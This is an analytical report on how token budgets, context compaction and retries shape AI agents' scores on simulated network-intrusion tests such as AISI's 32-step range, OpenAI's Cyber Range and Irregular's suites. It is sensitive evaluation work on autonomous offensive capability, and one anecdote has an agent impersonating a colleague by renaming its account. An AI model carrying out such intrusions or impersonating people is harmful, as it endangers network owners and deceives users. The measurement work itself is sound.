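# How much longer runs, context compaction and larger token budgets explain AI agents' better results on network intrusion tests

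## How AI agents are tested on network intrusions, and what limits a run

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes. Government institutes, AI companies and security firms test these agents on simulated computer networks to see how much of a break-in they can complete without human help. The results affect how companies release models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes three tests that OpenAI uses to help decide whether a model needs the safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability.

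AI agents' scores on network intrusion tests have risen fast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginner-level exercises. But testers were also changing the test conditions. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual settings allow. A model given ten times the token budget may therefore score higher without being more capable.

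### The agent loop

An AI agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the task and a list of tools the model may use. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word or part of a long one. Each reply is either a final answer or a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, adds the command and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back for another reply.

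One pass through this cycle, a command and its result, is a turn. (Bolin uses the word for something much bigger, namely everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can take in hundreds of commands. Testers who cap turns mean the small kind.)

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Each request Codex sends is self-contained and begins with an exact copy of the previous prompt. The results of a network scan on turn 3 are therefore available on turn 80 only if their text is still in the prompt, which gets longer with every command.

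The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the commands, manages the record and controls when the run stops. Testers use different scaffolds. For the company ranges, AISI used a simple one that alternates reasoning and acting. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex inside OpenAI's own Codex program, and whenever the agent gave up or asked for a hint, Irregular restarted it from where it had left off. For comparison, Irregular reran the challenges on older models, at least one of them in its own scaffold, so both the model and the scaffold vary even within the single table of results that OpenAI published.

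### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task is a self-contained security problem that tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or finding the flaw in a piece of cryptography. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent proves it has exploited a weakness by producing a hidden string (the flag). AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

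A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete many interdependent steps across several machines. A password found on one machine may not be needed until much later, on another, and an early mistake can leave the agent working in a part of the network that doesn't lead to its goal. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* states that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes.

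How much harder does chaining make things? Irregular has a scoring system for this, which it sets out in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. The people who build a test rate each step from 0 to 10 by the human skill it demands, and then combine the ratings s₁ to sₙ of the n steps:

scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

P, also from 0 to 10, rates the planning that the whole operation requires. Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest step counts most. Length also raises the score. Ten steps rated 3.0, each easy on Irregular's scale, combine to about 5.3, which is in the medium band, and planning can add up to two points more. The ratings are of difficulty for people, so the chain could be much harder than the formula suggests for a model that struggles to maintain a plan.

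### The test suites

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The goal is to get sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. The network spans four subnets (separate segments) and is deliberately vulnerable (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), and the agent starts with a foothold. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

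AISI reports how many attempts at this range reach the end and how many steps the average attempt completes. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished 3 attempts in 10 and averaged 22 steps. A model could raise its average by several steps without finishing a single attempt.

The number of attempts behind each figure also varies. In AISI's chart, Mythos Preview and two other recent models have ten runs each at up to 100 million tokens. Three older models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that. The two oldest, GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7, have no runs beyond 10 million, so the chart can't show how they would have done with a larger budget.

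Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model completed the longer, 32-step range first, so a step is not a common unit of difficulty across the two ranges. A model that fails on Cooling Tower has not necessarily failed on the industrial equipment, because the range also has ordinary office-computing sections, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck.

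OpenAI's test, Cyber Range, is a collection of scenarios rather than one long attack, and the GPT-5.3-Codex system card lists 15 of them. In each, the agent gets an abstract objective on an emulated network and must form a plan, exploit the kinds of weaknesses likely to exist in real systems, and chain those exploits together. OpenAI runs 16 trials per scenario and records a pass if at least one succeeds, so a model that succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. The overall score is the percentage of scenarios passed.

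OpenAI has also kept changing the test. It introduced Cyber Range in April 2025 and enlarged it in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The February update added four scenarios and patched an unintended weakness in another. The card's 47 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking corresponds to seven passes out of 15 scenarios, but four of the 15 have no entry for that model. Counting only the 11 with entries, the score would be 64 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the test networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. It also says they contain less clutter than a network people have used, which makes the right path easier to spot.

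Two of Irregular's test suites are relevant here. Its Atomic Challenges are narrow tasks with a single objective, in three domains: network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion of security tools. Despite its name, the first domain covers well-scoped problems, such as mapping a network or getting past a firewall, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent can complete a cyber range.

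CyScenarioBench is the suite that resembles a range. Irregular studies real incidents, maps the attackers' decisions as a tree of possible paths, and builds a new environment around that tree. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have seen them in training. Some include monitoring tools that react to the agent, or simulated employees who differ in how wary they are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists 11 scenarios and 22 Atomic Challenges of medium or hard difficulty. For each suite, it reports how many items the model solved at least once and its average success rate over all attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28 percent. OpenAI's one-in-16 rule is like the count of items solved at least once, while AISI's "3 in 10" is closer to the average success rate.

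### What ends a run

An agent that never finds the answer could issue commands indefinitely, so testers set limits. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for Inspect, the institute's open testing software, describes several kinds. A token budget caps the total number of tokens the model may process in one attempt, a turn limit caps the number of cycles, a time limit caps the runtime (clock time), and a cost limit caps the money spent. When a run hits any of these limits, it ends early and the software scores whatever the agent has done so far, which on a pass-or-fail task nearly always means a fail. The results therefore don't distinguish an agent that was stopped partway through a correct approach from one that hadn't found one.

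A run is also limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window is a property of the model, so a tester can't simply raise it. Every call sends the full record, so in a long run the record eventually no longer fits. Compaction replaces it with a shorter one, typically a summary that the model writes, so the agent can continue.

These limits don't convert into one another at fixed rates. To convert the published limits of two software benchmarks into tokens, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens a model had used in their own runs by the time each limit would have stopped it. On SWE-Bench Pro, limits of 50 and 250 turns corresponded to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times the turns meant about 34 times the tokens. TerminalBench limits clock time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and this twentyfold range corresponded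 to only about an eightfold range in tokens, presumably partly because many runs ended well before 3.3 hours.

Another problem with clock time is that the same agent takes fewer turns per hour when the servers running the model are busy. For this reason, Inspect can measure "working time", which excludes time the agent spends waiting for a connection or for a failed request to go through.

### The arithmetic of rereading

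The 34-fold jump follows from the loop. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and the model rereads the whole record every turn. On turn 1 it processes 2,000 tokens, on turn 2 it processes 4,000, and by turn 100 it is processing 200,000 at a time. The total after n turns is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

which for n = 100 is 10.1 million. The record holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 10 million, and all but 2 percent of that was rereading. Because the total grows with the square of the number of turns, doubling the budget buys only about 40 percent more turns. A budget of 50 million would run out at around turn 223.

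In practice, the run might end before it uses all 50 million tokens, because the model's context window can fill up first. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. In the example, a window of that size is full at turn 100, when four fifths of the token budget is still unspent.

Now suppose that the scaffold cuts the record to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000. The first 50 turns fill the record and use 2.55 million tokens. From then on the record climbs from 10,000 back to 100,000 every 45 turns, and each climb uses about 2.5 million. The average turn costs 56,000 tokens, however long the run has been going, and 50 million lasts roughly 900 turns. (Writing the summaries uses tokens too. If each one means reading 100,000 and producing 10,000, the total drops to about 860.)

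Putting the two allowances side by side shows how they interact. Each cell gives the approximate number of turns before the run has to stop, for a model with a 200,000-token window and ignoring the cost of the summaries:

| | Budget of 10 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 100 | 100 |
| Compaction at 100,000 tokens | 180 | 900 |

Raising the budget alone adds no turns here, compaction alone adds 80, and the two together add 800. Because 720 of those 800 turns require both changes, it makes little sense to divide the gain between them.

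The pattern depends on the assumed 2,000 new tokens a turn, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The SWE-Bench Pro figures imply roughly 400 or 500 under the same formula. An agent that added 500 tokens a turn would not fill a 200,000-token window until turn 400, after processing 40 million tokens, so it could use most of a 50-million-token budget without compaction. An intrusion agent whose commands return long listings would add closer to 2,000 tokens a turn.

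The dollar cost of a run doesn't rise in step with its token count, because providers can store the part of a prompt they have already processed and charge less to reread it. According to slides on token efficiency from UT Austin, rereading stored input costs a tenth as much as processing fresh input. At that rate, the 10.1 million tokens of the first 100 turns cost about as much as 1.2 million fresh ones, ignoring the higher price of the model's output. A cap in dollars would therefore let the agent run much longer than a token cap that looks equivalent.

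### Which tokens the testers count

"A budget of 50 million tokens" is therefore ambiguous until the tester says which tokens count. If the tester counted only the tokens the model writes, the example would use at most 200,000 over 100 turns, a fiftieth or less of the total, and a 50-million cap would place practically no limit on the run.

AISI almost certainly counts the tokens an agent rereads towards its token caps, though it doesn't say so explicitly. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, define the caps on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones as covering input, output and reasoning tokens (the last being text the model generates while working towards a reply). The agent's input includes the whole record on every turn. Inspect's rules are consistent with this, since its token limits count all tokens by default. When testers weight input and output differently,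 Inspect defines input as the full prompt, including stored parts. It isn't clear from AISI's manual whether the range runs kept the default.

The issue doesn't arise in the same form for Irregular's Atomic Challenges, because they cap turns. The tests of GPT-5.3-Codex allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, with compaction every 100,000 tokens. If each compaction cut the record to 10,000 tokens, as in the example, 1,000 turns would total about 56 million tokens, close to AISI's 50 million. Irregular doesn't say how short its compacted records are. For OpenAI's Cyber Range, the system card gives no limit on the length of a trial.

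| Test | Published cap on one attempt | Do reread tokens count? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow tasks | 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, depending on the test | Almost certainly, but not stated outright |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | 100 million tokens | Almost certainly, but not stated outright |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | None stated | Not stated |
| Irregular's Atomic Challenges | 1,000 turns (for GPT-5.3-Codex) | Not applicable to a cap on turns |
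| CyScenarioBench | None stated | Not stated |

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it limits one series of narrow-task tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. For harder narrow tasks, it has also used a limit of 50 million tokens.

Gaps like those in the table are also common outside security. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Of the 61 sources, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit.

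Results published under the same model name can come from different versions of the model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, and only the newer one completed both ranges. A score can also change when the model does not. On FrontierCyber, a newer Irregular suite that uses real products as targets, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's first report. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 34 of 226 for Sol. The 29 added challenges could explain all 15 extra solutions, and so could a more generous set-up. Readers therefore need to separate changes in the model from changes in its allowance before treating a higher score as progress.

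## How retries change the odds of finishing a long attack

Separating the two is difficult because extra tries at a step and greater skill at that step can produce the same result. A simple probability model shows how. Suppose an attack has n steps, the agent has to complete all of them, and it completes each one in a single try with probability p. This probability is the model's per-step skill: its chance of success when it already has what the step requires, such as a password from an earlier machine. (A try can take many turns.) If the agent gets one try per step and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing the whole attack is

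p^n

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses much the same model to explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. It treats a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

A larger budget lets the agent try again. With k tries per step, it fails a step only if all k tries fail, so the chance of completing the attack becomes

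(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and each try at a step succeeds with probability p = 0.7, an agent that gets one try per step finishes about once in 90,000 attempts. With the same skill, its chance of finishing rises to 5 percent with two tries per step, 42 percent with three and 77 percent with four.

Skill has an equally large effect. With one try per step, raising the success rate per step, p, from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the completion rate from 19 to 72 percent, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that the chance of finishing falls to one half at about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 14 steps for p = 0.95 and 69 for p = 0.99.

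The table gives the chance, in percent, of completing all 32 steps:

| Per-step skill (p) | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001 | 5 | 42 | 77 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 27 | 77 | 95 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 72 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 92 | 99.6 | over 99.9 |
| 0.99 | 72 | 99.7 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

An agent with p = 0.9 and two tries at each step has a 1 percent chance of failing a step, the same as an agent with p = 0.99 and one try. Both finish the attack 72 percent of the time, so a tester who recorded only completions could not tell them apart, however many runs they did. Similarly, a rise in the completion rate from 42 to 77 percent could come from giving an agent with p = 0.7 a fourth try at each step, or from using a better model with p = 0.8 that still gets three.

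Real budgets don't come divided into k tries per step. A token budget covers the whole run, so an agent that passes an easy step at once has more left for a hard one. This makes the effect of budget much sharper. At p = 0.7, an agent with 40 tries to spend as needed completes 32 steps 11 percent of the time, and with 50 tries it does so 86 percent of the time. With 64 it almost never fails, whereas the same 64 tries rationed at two per step give the 5 percent in the table. A model can therefore go from mostly failing to mostly finishing on a quarter more budget. (This treats every try as equally expensive. Without compaction, later tries cost more.)

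### What a failed try costs

The retry formula assumes that an agent loses only one try when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with one in which every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. At p = 0.7, an agent that keeps its progress needs about 46 tries on average to get through 32 steps, while one that starts over after each failure needs about 300,000.

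In a network intrusion, an attacker can usually retry a failed step without losing earlier progress, since a stolen password usually still works after the next exploit fails. But some steps allow only one try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a database attack that gets the attacker's address blocked. The paper calls such targets stateful, unlike tasks such as analysing a program on one's own machine, which an attacker can restart indefinitely. If two of the 32 steps allowed only one try, the 77 percent chance of finishing with four tries per step at p = 0.7 would fall to 38 percent.

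### Steps that stay failed

I expect the assumption that retries are independent would be the first to fail if checked against run logs. The extreme case is a step the model cannot do at all, where every retry fails.

If p, the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, is zero for even one step, retries can't raise the completion rate above zero, however good the model is at the other 31 steps.

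Retries also have limits in less extreme cases. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance at each step of settling on a wrong idea and keeping it for the rest of the run. Its completion rate on a 32-step attack then cannot exceed 0.95^32, or 19 percent, even with unlimited tries.

Agents do get stuck like this. Wei and colleagues gave an agent built on a small open model up to 30 rounds per security challenge, and it often repeated one command without making progress. Newer models seem better at avoiding this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read samples of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much more than an early version of GPT-4. But models still repeat themselves. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On three of their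 benchmarks, in mathematics, medicine and software, this rule ended at least 92 percent of the unsolved runs, and the token budget ended the rest. They did not do this analysis for their security tasks.

A failed attempt can also make the next one worse, because it stays in the record that the model rereads. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running sum. At each turn the model looked up a number and added it to the total, and the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so this may be a minor problem for recent agents.

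It is unsettled whether p stays constant along the chain. Ord's 2025 model had a constant failure rate per minute of human working time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted a new analysis in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. But Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that the rate falls. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mainly from the easier ones, and the pooled curve flattens even when the failure rate within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. For five of the stronger models, these runs suggest that the failure rate rises over at least part of a task, under assumptions that the data can't verify.

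### Noticing the failure

An agent retries a step only if it notices that the step failed. Suppose it notices nine failures in ten, and an unnoticed failure ruins the run. If each try has a 70 percent chance of success, allowing four tries per step gives a completion rate of 22 percent, compared with 77 percent if the agent noticed every failure. Unlimited tries raise the rate only to 26 percent.

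*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, so a larger budget would only have made the wait longer.

The same researchers had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. These figures don't show how often agents recover, because the sample contains no successful runs. Most of the tasks were also research questions, where a wrong belief can go uncorrected for a long time. Intrusion steps tend to give clearer feedback. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually see whether an exploit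 has worked, because a successful one produces access or data that the attacker didn't have before.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can use its token budget to retry within a single run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls this serial use, meaning one long attempt in which the agent can explore and correct its mistakes. Parallel use splits the same tokens across several shorter attempts, only one of which needs to succeed.

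If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability c, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − c)^n. A completion rate of 30 percent therefore means an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. AISI measured that rate for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones and for the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, with three successes in ten attempts each. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be from 29 percent to over 99 percent.

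OpenAI's Cyber Range counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of trials would therefore pass a scenario 81 percent of the time, and one that succeeds in 30 percent would pass almost always.

Applying the formula to an average over many tasks is risky. An average of 30 percent could mean that the agent always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the others, in which case four more attempts add nothing. Real results tend towards this pattern. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian, based on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60 percent.

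Whether to spend the budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones depends on why runs fail. If failures are independent and the agent keeps its progress, splitting the budget lowers the odds of finishing. At p = 0.7, a single attempt with 120 tries is practically certain to get through 32 steps. Three attempts with 40 tries each have a 30 percent chance of at least one success, and four attempts with 30 tries each have none, because 32 steps need at least 32 tries. Fresh starts help more if agents get stuck on wrong ideas. The agent with the 19 percent ceiling would succeed at least once in ten long attempts 88 percent of the time, provided it doesn't return to the same wrong idea in each new attempt.

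Measurements of retries show mixed results. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. On academic questions, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On command-line tasks, which are closer to hacking, it raised the rate only from 66 to 72 percent, and it helped only when the total budget was large. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on command-line tasks with the single long run. *SPROUT* (2026) reports that increasing parallel branches from 4 to 32 raised success on software tasks from 75.2 to 77.9 percent but more than tripled the token count. Extra rounds that built on feedback from earlier ones were more efficient.

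The best way to divide a token budget can also lie between one long session and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave agents open-ended problems with a running score. The agents at first improved faster than they would have by starting again, but later improved more slowly. On a shape-packing problem with 100 million tokens in total, three medium sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. An intrusion test gives less credit for partial progress, so short sessions would probably do worse there.

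### Measurements that would separate the causes

A tester has to look at individual steps to tell the two 72 percent agents apart, because the first succeeds on its first try 90 percent of the time and the second 99 percent. Testers could record the share of steps an agent has passed after one try, two tries and so on, at several budgets. If each try had an independent 70 percent chance of success, the share of steps still unsolved would fall from 30 percent after one try to 9 percent after two, 2.7 percent after three and 0.8 percent after four. If the share levelled off instead, the agent would be stuck or unable to do some of the steps. A better model would lower the share left unsolved after the first try, while a larger budget would let the agent make more tries.

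Distinguishing p = 0.7 from p = 0.8 takes roughly 290 first tries per model, and ten runs of a 32-step range can provide up to 320. Collecting enough tries is easier than deciding where one try ends and the next begins in a log of several hundred commands.

Steps also differ in difficulty, so testers need the results for each step as well as the average. In Irregular's worked example of its scoring system, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, moving to a second machine rates 3.4 and a later round of data collection only 0.8. One hard step can sharply lower the completion rate. If 31 steps have p = 0.7 and one has p = 0.1, four tries at each give a completion rate of 27 percent, compared with 77 percent if all 32 had p = 0.7. A new model that improved only on the hard step could therefore nearly triple the completion rate while its average per-step skill barely changed.

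Testers can study late steps without running the whole attack by starting the agent from a prepared state, with the earlier steps already done. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the conclusions from such tests depend on whether a failed try erases the agent's progress. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, its chance of completing the chain is then at most 1 percent within 169 further tries if every failure erases its progress, but within only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better at a step in a real run than from the prepared state. It might do better, for instance, if it had learned something useful about the network during the earlier steps.

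Zhao proposes an experiment that avoids prepared states. Researchers would run the same task repeatedly at several lengths, each a continuation of the last, and plant errors to see whether the agent recovers. On a cyber range, they could set the goal at step 8, then 16, then 32. If the completion rate fell faster between the later goals than the number of added steps would predict, either the agent would be getting worse as the run went on or the later steps would be harder. Starting some runs at step 16 with a clean record would help show which.

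## The case that larger token budgets produced the gains

The most direct way to measure the effect of a larger token budget is to test the same model and vary only the point at which its run ends. AISI has done this on narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, and the results are the best evidence that agents did better because testers let them use more tokens.

The strongest version of the argument is that token caps used to make agents fail whether or not they had the skill to succeed. A long attack takes many tokens, whichever model carries it out, and testers stopped agents well short of that number. When testers raised the cap, agents began to finish. AISI makes a weaker claim in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). It calls the compute available to an agent a major driver of its measured capability, but also reports that newer models gain more from compute than older ones do.

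AISI's evidence takes the form of capability curves, which plot success against budget. A tester can draw a whole curve from one set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues give the formula. If run i ends with score sᵢ and first reached that score after κᵢ tokens, the average score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that finds the flag after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 50 million. The model, the scaffold and even the commands are identical at both points, so a better model can't explain the rise. The method does assume that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. An agent that knew it was running out of tokens might have tried a quicker route.

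### The joint study with Irregular

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a joint study of this kind. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Until then, extra budget had rarely changed results. Many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and they stopped making progress early. In the new runs, success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and kept gaining at higher budgets. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

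In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That increase in budget equals 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the same model would need around 650 million tokens to reach 50 percent.

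The gains could be so regular because different tasks need different numbers of tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines tasks one at a time and finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The agent's success rate on each task therefore climbs steeply around one budget. If those budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling brings about the same number of new tasks within reach, and the average success rate over all tasks rises in a smooth line.

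An agent's chance of completing a given task rises much more slowly with budget if it restarts from scratch on each attempt. When attempts are short, independent and individually unlikely to succeed, raising the chance of at least one success from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 22 times the budget. In the earlier model of a 32-step attack, an agent that keeps its progress needs only about a quarter more budget for the same increase.

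AISI has since reported an example of a task that an agent fails at one budget and solves reliably at a larger one. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six narrow tasks that AISI estimates would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, but not the sixth. With no cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

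AISI and Irregular say their samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to give precise success rates. The 8 percent figure is especially uncertain. In the 71-task version of the suite that McFadyen and colleagues used, 8 percent would be about six tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also report that the joint study made ten attempts per task. If a model had a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving a task within 10 million tokens, all ten attempts would fail 35 percent of the time. If one of them then succeeded at 20 million, the task would seem to need the larger budget, when more attempts at the smaller one might have been enough.

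Neither organisation explains how it picked its subset of tasks. If they favoured tasks that models had not yet solved, late solutions would be more common in the study than in the full suites. This would change the size of the effect, but it wouldn't account for the rise along each curve.

### The budget curves on The Last Ones

In its April 2026 evaluation of the first version of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that models got further through the 32-step range as their token budgets grew, up to the 100 million tokens it tested. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. AISI's chart plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. The technology site The Decoder describes a later version in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early and the newest climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

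No model that AISI tested could complete the range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 10-million-token cap it used for most runs of older models, it would still have recorded no completions.

But a budget of 30 million tokens was not enough by itself. AISI gave Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex five runs each at up to 100 million tokens, and none of the runs finished. Five runs per model is not many, since a model that finishes one attempt in ten would fail all five 59 percent of the time. Even so, 15 failures at more than three times the 30 million minimum are hard to explain by budget alone.

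Results at the largest budgets also only partly support the budget explanation. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models' average progress at 50 million and 100 million tokens. They counted a model as having levelled off if its average progress was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off, while the other three models were still improving.

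That threshold is very low. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average by 0.6 points, or about two points per tenfold increase in tokens. "Still improving" could therefore mean that one run completed one more step after 50 million tokens, while "levelled off" means that no run completed any more steps after that point.

The second 50 million tokens added essentially nothing for either Sonnet 4.5 or Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think the two flat curves have opposite causes. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

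### Human time and tokens

AISI attributes these results to longer tasks needing more tokens. To test this, it took 78 of its own narrow security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it and compared this with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take people longer also took more tokens. Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, the relationship is less likely to result from agents wasting more tokens on hard problems.

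Two selection effects could still distort the relationship between token use and human time. Many models solve the easy tasks many times, so the solution that used the fewest tokens is likely to have used unusually few, while a hard task may have only one or two solutions to choose from. This would make token use appear to rise faster with human time than it does. Tasks that need more tokens than the testers allowed don't appear in the data, which would have the opposite effect.

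How fast do tokens rise? AISI's footnote describes a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The natural reading is

tokens = a × (human time)^b

with b between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long would then need between 18 and 60 times the tokens. But the same footnote gives examples that rise much faster. A one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week of work costs billions. Going from a thousand to a million tokens is a factor of 1,000 for 60 times the human time, which makes b about 1.7. Even going from 10,000 to a million would make it 1.1.

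The table shows what each exponent would imply if a one-minute task cost 5,000 tokens:

| Exponent b | 1 hour | 8 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88,000 | 380,000 | 720,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 2.4 million | 6 million | 12 million |
| 1.4 | 1.7 million | 34 million | 125 million | 340 million |
| 1.7 | 5.3 million | 180 million | 860 million | 2.8 billion |

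(The 1.4 row uses 1/0.7, or 1.43.)

The conflict would be smaller if the exponent described the reverse relationship, in which human time rises with tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Tokens would then rise with human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, and the upper end comes close to AISI's examples. AISI's main text describes tokens as rising in proportion to human time, which fits either reading because both ranges include 1.0. McFadyen and colleagues don't give an exponent for human time, and AISI's footnote describes the analysis behind its figure as forthcoming, so it is unclear which quantity the exponent applies to.

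The direction of the fit matters when points are scattered around a line, because a fit of tokens on human time and a fit of human time on tokens can both give exponents below 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, on a set of public programming and mathematics problems, the tokens GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer rose with human solving time to the power of 0.64. Human time explained 54 percent of the variation in tokens, with both on logarithmic scales. An ordinary least-squares fit in the other direction would give an exponent of 0.54/0.64, or about 0.84, which falls between 0.7 and 1.0 even though it describes a different relationship.

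The few security results that can be checked don't all fit one relationship between task length and tokens. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. An eight-hour task solved within that budget fits an exponent of 1.0 or less and contradicts the statement that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens. The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours and needs at least 30 million tokens, which falls between the rows for exponents of 1.0 and 1.4. So a task about twice as long as the longest narrow ones needed at least 12 times the tokens.

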